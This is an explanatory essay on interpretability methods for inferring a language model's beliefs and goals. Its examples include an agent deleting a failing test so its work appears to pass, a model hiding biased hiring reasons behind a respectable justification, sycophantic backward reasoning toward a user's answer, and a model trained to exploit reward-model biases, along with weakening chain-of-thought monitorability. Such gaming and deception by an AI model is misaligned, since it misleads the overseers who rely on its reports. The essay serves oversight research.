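# What a complete account of a language model's beliefs and goals would require

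## Language models' internal states and the meaning of "belief" and "goal"

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from an enormous amount of text, to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do the AI agents that write software or carry out office work. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody decides in advance what a model will represent about the world or what it will aim for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out after training by studying the computation inside the model. They can find many of the concepts a model uses and trace some of the steps that lead to an answer, but it is harder to determine what the model believes and what it is trying to bring about.

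### How a language model works

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector), passes these vectors through a series of computations called layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. For example, given the prompt "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein use this example in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). To write longer text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

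A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that fix how each layer transforms its input, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, training starts from random weights. The model predicts the next word trillions of times, and after each attempt a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more conversational and better at giving users what they want.

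Once training ends the weights stay fixed. What changes from prompt to prompt is the activations: an activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token while it runs. Two things happen at each layer. A mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network works on each token's vector separately. Both add their results to a running vector at each token position instead of replacing it. This running vector is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After layer $\ell$ the stream at a given position is

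$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector the token started with, $a_k$ is what attention adds at layer $k$, and $m_k$ is what the small network adds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, stress how useful this sum is. Because the contributions simply add up, researchers can ask how much each component put in.

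Anyone who has the model's files can read all of these numbers, change them, and run the model again. No neuroscientist has that kind of access to a brain. The numbers alone don't explain the model, so interpretability researchers have built a few tools to derive explanations from them.

### Features, probes and circuits

Single neurons would be the natural things to label, but many of them respond to several concepts that have nothing to do with each other. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in activation space (the space of all possible activations) that appears to stand for one concept or property. If features really are directions, an activation $h$ is approximately a weighted sum of them,

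$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly it is present. A model may well pack in far more features than the space has dimensions, by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Barez and colleagues regard the linear picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found representations that it describes badly.

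A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which it learns without being told which concepts to look for. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied the method to the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) writes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that the largest dictionary had 34 million features, with about 100 active at a time, and that just under half seemed interpretable. The last figure is somewhat uncertain because Claude itself did the interpreting. One feature became active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and for pictures of it.

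A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether the sentence the model is reading is true. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

Researchers can test whether a direction in a model's activations affects its behaviour by steering, which means adding a vector along that direction and seeing what changes. When Anthropic researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude, the model kept bringing up the bridge, which is decent evidence that the feature's direction plays a causal part in what Claude writes about.

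A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a step of computation. In a well-known example, two attention heads (the units that make up attention) together detect a repeated pattern in the prompt and continue it. Circuits are rarely tidy, though. Quanta Magazine reports that some models contain many separate groups of components that do exactly the same thing, and that when researchers switch one part off, other parts sometimes perform its function.

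### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Suppose these tools show that a model's features for *kill* and *humans* are both active. Chalmers points out that the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A list of active concepts does not show which. Finding an active feature for negation would help only a little, because a passage usually has several clauses and the negation could belong to any of them.

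The list lacks the proposition, the complete content that the concepts combine to form. For example, the concepts *Golden Gate Bridge* and *large* can form the proposition *the Golden Gate Bridge is large*, which, unlike either concept, can be true or false.

A complete account must identify both the propositions a model represents and its attitude to each one, such as believing it, fearing it, supposing it or aiming at it. For example, imagine that an agent is repairing a piece of software and its activations represent the proposition *the failing test is gone*. (A test here is a short program that checks whether the software works.) The agent may have just discovered that a colleague deleted the test. It may be working out what would happen if somebody did, or guarding against the deletion. Or it may be about to delete the test itself so that its work appears to pass. The proposition is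 the same in each case, but a supervisor would urgently want to know about the last case and hardly need to know about the first. Chalmers similarly distinguishes an AI system that believes a war has broken out from one that has a war as its goal.

The names that researchers give to features can obscure what the features do. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, labeled as sycophancy, was active when the model flattered its user. The model might have been using the concept of sycophancy, or even have had the goal of being sycophantic, but the feature may simply mark a habit, since, as Chalmers notes, people can flatter without having any concept of flattery. He uses "propositional interpretability" for the search for whole attitudes, such as beliefs and goals, as distinct from the search for concepts. Its long-term target is a running log of what a system believes and aims at.

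### Belief, credence and goal

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is. The most workable definitions for interpretability are functional, which means they identify a state by what it does in the system, regardless of what it consists of or whether anyone is conscious of it.

A belief, in this sense, is a state that represents something as true and guides behaviour accordingly. In Herrmann and Levinstein's version for language models, the model internally tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the tag along with other information to work out what to output. A pattern of activity that correlates with the truth is not a belief if nothing later in the computation depends on it, because the model isn't using that information. A direction that changes the output when researchers intervene on it is not a belief either if it doesn't track what is true.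 Chalmers similarly sorts the main principles in theories of mental content into those about information (what a state correlates with) and those about use (what it causes), and notes that theorists increasingly rely on both.

Beliefs also need some stability. If a model gives the same wrong answer however the user words a question, this naturally suggests that it has a false belief. Chalmers suggests that a model whose answer changes with the wording makes different judgments on different occasions and has no settled belief, as also happens with people.

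Credence is degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1. Someone with credence 0.25 in rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four. The probabilities a language model gives to next tokens are forecasts about text, so its credences about the world can't be read directly from them. A model continuing a fairy tale can give "dragon" a probability near 1 as the next word without having any credence that dragons exist.

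A goal is an outcome that a system selects actions to bring about, given its beliefs. This is close to what Chalmers calls the belief-desire-action principle, under which a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. We therefore need to know a system's beliefs to infer its goals from its actions. Suppose the software agent deletes the failing test. It may have been tidying up if it believed the test was out of date, but it was probably hiding a real fault if it believed the test had found one. A supervisor who sees only the deletion can't tell which goal the agent had.

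A goal in this sense is also different from a training objective. The training algorithm shaped the weights by rewarding next-token prediction, but researchers have to study the finished model to learn whether it selects its actions in order to predict text well or to do something else.

Beliefs and goals can be active or stored. A sleeping person, for example, still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call stored states dispositional and active ones occurrent. In neural networks, Chalmers places occurrent states in the activations and dispositional states in the weights. Hidden goals are hard to find because most of the tools described above work on activations, so they can detect only what the current prompt has made active. A goal that becomes active in one situation out of a million is always in the weights, but a researcher who never creates that situation may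 never detect it.

### Why the question matters in practice

People already rely on models' own accounts of their reasons, and those accounts can be wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. It could base its choice partly on race or gender and then give a respectable justification. An employer who can read only the justification has no good way to find out. Deliberate deception is also hard to detect from what a model says, because by definition that differs from what it believes.

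Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. For several years, reading these steps was a partial remedy. By late 2026, the most capable models were doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. In September, Chivers (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* that the model did more of its thinking where humans can't follow it. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) linked better next-word prediction, along with some changes in model design, to stronger reasoning without written steps. OpenAI's researchers expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable, though they call their measures imperfect. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, found in *Evidence & Trends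 in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. As models write down less of their reasoning, overseers have to learn more from the models' activations and weights.

### The objection that models have no minds

Some philosophers and computer scientists think it is a mistake to talk about a model's beliefs at all. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words like "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see language models as more human than they are. Part of his argument is that a bare language model only predicts sequences of words, and so does not really know anything.

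Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument confuses what a process selects for with how the result works. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans came to track the truth in at least some domains because this helped. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. This seems right, but it shows only that models could have beliefs.

A deeper version of the objection is that beliefs are mental states, so a system without a mind can't have any. Chalmers avoids this objection by proposing "generalized propositional attitudes", which explain behaviour as beliefs and desires do but don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has them in a minimal form, since it can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers similarly speaks of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Many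 established theories would allow ordinary beliefs as well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) examines language agents, which are programs built around a language model, and concludes that they can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of accounts. One exception may be the view that the roles that define belief and desire come from the science of human cognition, since a system built very differently from a human might not have states that fill those roles.

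Generalized attitudes could be more useful for describing a language model than for describing the thermostat. Calling 70 degrees the thermostat's goal adds little to a description of its switch, but a correct account of a language model's beliefs and goals would help people predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried. Whether such an account exists for a given model is an open empirical question. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that researchers may look inside a model and find nothing that plays the role of belief, in which case they think describing the model as having beliefs would not be very useful.

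## What circuit tracing shows and what it leaves unsettled

Circuit tracing tracks how a language model gets from a prompt to the next word of its output. Two Anthropic papers set out an influential version in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Each tracing produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features were active on one prompt and how strongly each influenced the others and the output. Functional definitions identify beliefs and goals by what they do, so a diagram of what a model's features do seems like a natural place to look for them.

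### How researchers build an attribution graph

Since single neurons are poor units for such a diagram, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to do the work of the layers' small networks (the MLPs) with features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation that already exists, whereas a transcoder imitates a computation: it reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out. In the cross-layer kind, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

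$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists how active each feature is, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. The $W$ matrices are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input passes a threshold. Training penalises the transcoder for inaccurate estimates and for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.

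Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, a rough copy of the original. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement agreed with the original about the most likely next token on 50% of test prompts, excluding tokens that were easy for the original to predict. That match is too loose to explain a particular answer, so the researchers build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the transcoder's estimate and the true MLP output. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no interpretation. The researchers also fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) at their values from the original model's run on the prompt. These two steps guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the original's output, so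 the match is not evidence that the two models reach it by the same steps.

Freezing attention, along with some scaling factors, makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. A feature's total input is simply the sum of the edges that lead to it.

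Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. Researchers label the features and group similar ones into "supernodes" by hand, because Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic grouping that was good enough.

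The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers suppress or boost groups of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku an incomplete sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it output "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and *capital* together to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the output changed to "Sacramento".

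### The rhyme that Haiku planned

Lindsey and colleagues expected a language model to improvise its rhymes, choosing the last word of a line only when it got there, because it writes one token at a time. They gave Haiku the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Then they traced the final word back to its causes.

Important parts of the circuit were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features on the word "it" activated features for rhyming with that sound, which activated features for two candidate endings, *rabbit* and *habit*. These candidate features fed into features at the end of the second line that promote the output "rabbit".

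The researchers tested this by suppressing the *rabbit* and *habit* features and adding a feature for *green*, which they had found in a different poem. They repeated the intervention at each token, and it affected the final word only when they made it at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. The *rabbit* features helped to select "like" in the middle of the line, through features for comparisons, and suppressing the *rabbit* features led the model to a transition that suited "habit" instead. When the researchers let the model rewrite the whole line under these interventions, it changed the sentence structure to end on the new word.

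To test how general the effect was, the researchers took a random sample of 25 poems and injected either *rabbit* or *green*. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. A poem about moonlight, for example, got the line "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One line counted as a success for *rabbit* ends in "a timid hare", which may mean that the feature represents the animal as well as the word. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder had no features for the other planned words, or Haiku doesn't always plan.

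The injections are stronger evidence than the suppressions here, because silencing part of a model can change its answer even if that part doesn't hold the answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, demonstrated this with a small open model answering questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the correct answer's lead over the alternative by 27%, while silencing random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz instead gave the 12 neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions, the lead barely changed. The neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal that the model needs for all such questions, and there was no sign that they carried information specific to Paris. The rhyme experiment passes a harder test, because injecting different words produced different and appropriate lines.

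### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also say that the published cases are successes, and that even in those they describe only a small fraction of what the model was doing. So the rhyme result shows that planning happens in Haiku, but not how often.

Some of the missing computation is in the error nodes. The largest Haiku transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, averaged across layers. This measures how far its estimates are from the true MLP outputs, but the gap could matter a lot or a little for a given answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure how much of a graph's influence runs through error nodes. In one example graph, features and prompt tokens supplied 80% of the input to the other nodes, weighted by each node's importance, but only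 61% of the influence of complete paths from prompt to output avoided error nodes altogether. In a worse case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had prompted the refusal.

The steps between the remaining features may also be partly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in a local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies compounded over later layers. The graphs are probably more reliable about short steps than about long chains, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on interventions that change the original model's output.

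### From a traced circuit to a belief or a goal

A well-tested graph shows that particular content inside the model helped to produce a particular answer, and by what route. Neither the answer nor a list of active features could show that. The California experiment shows that Haiku reached "Austin" partly through an intermediate step representing the state, although the graph also contains a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Haiku could have given the same answer if it had only memorised that "Austin" follows sentences like the one about Dallas.

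The couplet comes closer still to meeting the functional definition of a goal. Haiku had a word to end the line on, wrote earlier words that led to it, and wrote different ones when the researchers changed the ending. It seems fair to call this a goal, though a tiny one that lasts for a single line. Supervisors mostly want to know whether a model has aims that persist across conversations and what it treats as true, and these are much harder to infer from a circuit.

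A feature's label identifies a concept without showing the model's attitude toward it. The *green* feature that served as a plan in the rhyme experiment is also active on the word "green" in many ordinary contexts, including misspellings. Its label would be the same whether the model was reading the word, writing it or planning to write it. Lindsey and colleagues could call it a plan only because of where it was active and what happened when they intervened on it. The Dallas graph has the same limitation for belief. It shows the model using *Texas* as the state that contains Dallas, as a believer would, but a model continuing a novel in which Dallas had joined Oklahoma could use *Oklahoma* the same way without believing that Dallas is in Oklahoma.

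Graphs sometimes show that a model handles the same content in two ways. When Haiku was given a line of code containing (4 + 5) * 3, its features for 4 + 5 pushed towards the output "9". They also fed a computation that treated 9 as an intermediate result, because other features indicated that a multiplication was still to come. A distinction between asserting something and supposing it might be visible in a similar way. Researchers would have to find it separately for each attitude, because no node in the graph marks an attitude.

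Beliefs need some stability across wordings and situations, but an attribution graph covers only one prompt. Graphs are hard to compare because their features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all twelve. They also tried to identify connections between features that hold on every prompt. Most were hard to interpret, partly because the calculated connection between two features can be strong even if they are never active together.

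Researchers who look for the circuit behind a whole task also have trouble finding one that is both specific to the task and consistent across examples. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of large components, such as whole MLPs, with circuits made of single neurons. The large components recurred from example to example, but disabling one task's circuit harmed an unrelated task about as much as the original task. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but only a small fraction of the neurons recurred across examples. A common remedy is to average over many examples, but *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that averaging always returns one circuit, even if the model solves different examples in different ways. Yavuz's results are slightly more encouraging. Groups of neurons chosen on one wording of a riddle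 had similar effects when Yavuz rephrased it, though much weaker effects on other riddles.

A graph shows only active features, but an inactive feature can explain an answer. Haiku, for example, has features that make it say it can't answer a question. They are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer about someone, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph doesn't show them. Lindsey and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin". This comparison works when the researcher already suspects what is missing.

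A graph with no trace of a harmful goal is weak evidence that the model has none. The goal may be inactive on this prompt, the transcoder may lack a feature for it, or it may be in the error nodes. Lindsey et al. traced a hidden aim in a model that their colleagues had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, but already knew what the aim was.

A graph built with frozen attention patterns shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku correctly picked option B, and the graph traced that choice to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. They found many cases in which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

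This omission especially matters for studying goals, since what a system attends to often depends on its goals. In another experiment, Haiku had to work out a cosine that it couldn't calculate and then multiply it by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The graph showed the model working backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. The model's written reasoning gave no hint of this. But the graph could not show why the model attended to the user's suggestion. It might have been trying to please the user, or it might use any nearby number, and these explanations imply very different goals. Anthropic's researchers have kept working on the problem. Their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, lists a progress report on attention from April 2025 and a new approach to transcoders from later that year.

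### When several circuits fit the same behaviour

Even if circuit tracing fully explained attention and left no error nodes, there could still be more than one good explanation of the same answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network has one input, which is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, that each copy it. The output is 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher deletes B, the network still works, so A looks like the circuit. Deleting A instead makes B look like the circuit. Preferring the smaller explanation doesn't help, because the two are the same size. The evidence supports the conclusion that either pathway is sufficient.

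Finer interventions settle this case. When the input is 0, forcing either A or B to 1 switches the output on, so only a description that includes both nodes is fully accurate. In a large network, some pathways may be redundant in one context but not in another, and finding the interventions that would settle such cases is an open problem.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to build XOR from simpler logic gates, so it makes sense to ask which way the network uses. The researchers searched in two directions:

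| Search | What counted as a success | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | A subnetwork that computes XOR perfectly on its own | 85 |
| Then its interpretation | An assignment of logic gates to the subnetwork's neurons that fits their activations | 535.8 per circuit on average, about 45,500 in all |
| Algorithm first | A place in the network that responds to interventions exactly as one of two candidate algorithms does | 159, with both algorithms among them |

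Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. None of the networks had a unique circuit interpretation. The counts fell when the researchers trained one network to compute several functions at once, up to about four, so a language model, which must learn many skills, may allow fewer competing explanations than these toy networks do.

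Different circuits in a language model can perform the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, an early language model, on a standard task of identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. They searched for a circuit that could do the task alone, then searched again, penalising any overlap with the first. Both circuits scored 100%, but they shared only 96 of the 2,351 connections that appeared in either. Across twenty such searches, only 11 connections appeared every time.

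The low overlap between these circuits may make them look more separate than they are. Chen and colleagues also found three connections that alone achieved 86.7% on the task. Removing any one of them from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. Most of the circuits do seem to rely on something in common, even if no single connection is indispensable. Circuits that avoided all three connections worked well only when the researchers split the task by the order in which the names appear.

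Researchers disagree about whether circuits that look different are different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small models in the open Pythia family, using a simple copying task with words that varied in how common they were. Connections that seemed specific to rare or common words also helped with words of other frequencies, and a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance in every model but the smallest. The researchers conclude that the search for circuits samples from a set of interchangeable subnetworks. They also correctly detected two mechanisms in small models trained to follow two separate rules, which shows that their tests can find real differences.

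Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis of GPT-2 and got a much more discouraging result. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings that earlier researchers had used, and turned each of the 7,561 usable circuits into a standard statement about how the model does its task, of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Two statements drawn at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. Of the two most common statements, one placed the behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers. The circuits' functions were almost uncorrelated. But about a third of the circuits had only ten connections, so Mahale may partly have been comparing fragments. When Mahale held circuit size fixed and left it out of the statement, the disagreement fell to 27%. Both papers could be right, because Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly changed the inputs and Mahale mainly changed the method.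 But it is hard to be confident about either result, because the evidence comes from small models and one or two narrow tasks.

None of these experiments tested graphs of transcoder features; they used neurons, components or the connections between them. Attribution graphs are less exposed in one respect, because they keep parallel pathways instead of searching for a single minimal circuit. Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways at work on almost every prompt. But the choice of transcoder can still change the explanation. For an analogy between cities and countries, Ameisen and colleagues found that one kind of transcoder produced a chain of seven *Copenhagen* features, which the cross-layer kind collapsed into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a loop in which *Copenhagen* and *Denmark* features reinforce each other. If the original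 model contains that loop, the shorter graph is wrong about how the model works.

Several authors reply that we should not require a unique explanation. Chen and colleagues hold that each circuit is causally meaningful and is one valid realisation among many. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) rejects the idea of one true decomposition and defends explanatory pluralism, the view that different descriptions serve different purposes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that comparing interpretations meaningfully requires accepting some non-uniqueness. Méloux and colleagues themselves concede that explanations which predict and control behaviour may be good enough, and they point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions.

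This is a good reply for someone who wants to predict or steer a model, but how far it helps with beliefs depends on how the rival circuits differ. If two circuits both carry the information that Dallas is in Texas and both use it to reach Austin, a functional account can say that the model has the belief and stores it twice. Yavuz's riddles may contain cases like this. One of them leads from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to his enemy Scar, and altering 12 neurons made the models answer "Simba" instead. Among the riddles whose answers could be flipped this way, either of two separate subsets of the 12 neurons was enough on its own in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. These duplicates don't obviously conflict. The 535.8 interpretations per circuit are more troubling, because they differ over what the same circuit's neurons represent. If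 no feasible intervention on a language model could settle such a difference, there might be no fact about which intermediate proposition the model had used.

### Agents and longer tasks

Most of the successes so far concern a single word in a short text. But goals matter most in the work of AI agents, which read web pages or files, act, read the results and act again, often for hundreds of steps. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested how well interpretability tools other than attribution graphs work on agents. Several of the obstacles they met would affect any method that traces one output at a time.

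Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and carried out tasks on live websites, such as finding a particular used car. At each step it had to choose from a list of actions available on the page. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions it chose something that wasn't on the list, often typing into a search box that didn't exist. The researchers tried to correct this by amplifying and weakening many combinations of components. The best combination fixed 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. Steering along a direction found by a probe fixed 85% and spoiled 7%, but it lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions.

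Part of the trouble was that the cause of a choice varied between steps. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same value and could recover it from its own history even when the researchers corrupted the list of actions. Circuit methods also need pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as one about Dallas and one about Oakland, and these pairs are hard to make for an agent. Aghzal and colleagues tried deleting the valid action the agent had chosen, but the agent invented an action in only 38% of cases, and after a single step the runs with and without the deletion had diverged too far to compare.

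## What a complete account would have to contain

A traced circuit can provide evidence for a belief or a goal, but it doesn't settle what counts as finding one. In the 1970s, philosophers worked on a version of this problem about people. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an investigator who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind. The investigator must use those facts to "solve for the rest": Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words.

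### Solving for Karl

The physical facts cover Karl's movements, the light and sound that reach him, the workings of every part of his body, his history, and how all of these depend on one another. Nobody could know so much, but Lewis's question was theoretical. He wanted to know how far the physical facts determine the mental ones, and by what principles. He proposed six principles that a correct interpretation of Karl must satisfy, at least roughly.

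Under the principle of charity, the interpreter should credit Karl with the beliefs and desires he ought to have. This doesn't mean assuming that Karl agrees with the interpreter. In its refined form, the principle asks what the interpreter would have concluded from Karl's evidence and training, mistakes included. Under the rationalization principle, Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to state this in terms of decision theory: of the actions open to Karl, the one he takes should have the highest expected utility, or tie for it. In one standard form, the expected utility of an action $a$ is

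$$EU(a) = \sum_s C(s \mid a)\, U(a, s)$$

where $s$ ranges over the ways things might turn out, $C(s \mid a)$ is Karl's credence in $s$ if he does $a$, and $U(a, s)$ is how much he wants that result.

The remaining principles concern language. Karl and his neighbours follow a convention of speaking truthfully. The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules. What he is disposed to say normally reveals what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive. His attitudes are the same whether the interpreter states them in Karl's language or another. Lewis preferred to work out the attitudes first and treat Karl's speech as one more kind of behaviour to explain. That order suits an overseer who can't assume a model is honest.

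Donald Davidson, who named radical interpretation in 1973, allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* illustrates the resulting ambiguity with a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". She may believe that emeralds are green and use "blue" to mean green, or she may use "blue" to mean blue and falsely believe that emeralds are blue. Davidson thought that there is no fact about which interpretation is correct.

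Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, also starts from behaviour. To take his "intentional stance" toward a system is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett counts any system as a genuine believer if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. On his view, internal states count as representations only through their role in producing that behaviour. If two interpretations predict equally well, there may be no further fact about which is right.

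According to Chalmers, approaches based only on behaviour have gradually lost favour to ones like Lewis's, which also use facts about the system's internals. There is good reason to use both kinds of evidence for language models, because a model that works out the answer "Austin" and one that has memorised it behave the same on that prompt but may behave differently on another.

### Thought logging

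Chalmers proposes a computational version of Lewis's problem. The task is to determine a network's attitudes from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with any relevant facts about its environment. Lewis's investigator was fictional, but engineers have almost all the computational facts about a model. They lack a theory for deriving its attitudes from those facts.

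Chalmers suggests *thought logging* as a concrete goal for the field. This means building a system that takes in the computational facts and outputs a running list of the model's attitudes. In his toy example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. *Reason logging* would add links from each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it, and *mechanism logging* would add the internal parts responsible.

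Researchers could build a much weaker version with existing tools. Chalmers points out that they could attach a sparse autoencoder to a model while it works and record which features are active at every token. This would produce a log of concepts, without propositions or attitudes. A model's written chain of thought, by contrast, already consists of sentences and sometimes includes goals and probabilities. But it can be wrong about the model's reasons, and it probably leaves out a great deal.

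### A checklist for the log

Lewis suggested that each entry record that a person believes or desires a proposition, to what degree and at what time, and identify the proposition by a sentence that expresses it in a given context. An overseer of an AI agent needs more information. We can decide what else to include by asking what mistake the overseer would make without it.

Imagine a coding agent that has to get a shop's software ready for release. One test checks that a 10% discount on a $100 order gives a price of $90. It fails because the program charges $100.

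Each entry needs a *content*, which must be a whole proposition, and an *attitude*. If the content is not a whole proposition, an overseer could confuse "the test shows that the program is wrong" with "the program shows that the test is wrong" and approve a bad repair. The overseer also needs the attitude, to avoid mistaking idle exploration for a plan to delete the test, or the reverse.

The *strength* of an attitude can reverse a prediction. Suppose the agent values editing an out-of-date test at 1, editing a sound test at −9 and leaving the test alone at 0. If its credence that the test is out of date is $C$, then

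$$EU(\text{edit}) = C - 9(1 - C) = 10C - 9$$

which is above zero only if $C$ is greater than 0.9. An agent with credence 0.85 leaves the test alone, and one with credence 0.95 edits it, though both could appear in a cruder log as believing that the test is out of date. For goals, a number alone is no use, because the zero and the unit of desire are arbitrary. The entry should give a comparison, such as that the agent wants the tests to pass more than it wants the discount to be right.

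The log should also record each state's *effect on behaviour*. For example, the agent's activations may encode that company policy forbids changing tests. If the processes that select its actions don't use this information, an overseer who relies on its presence will trust the agent too much.

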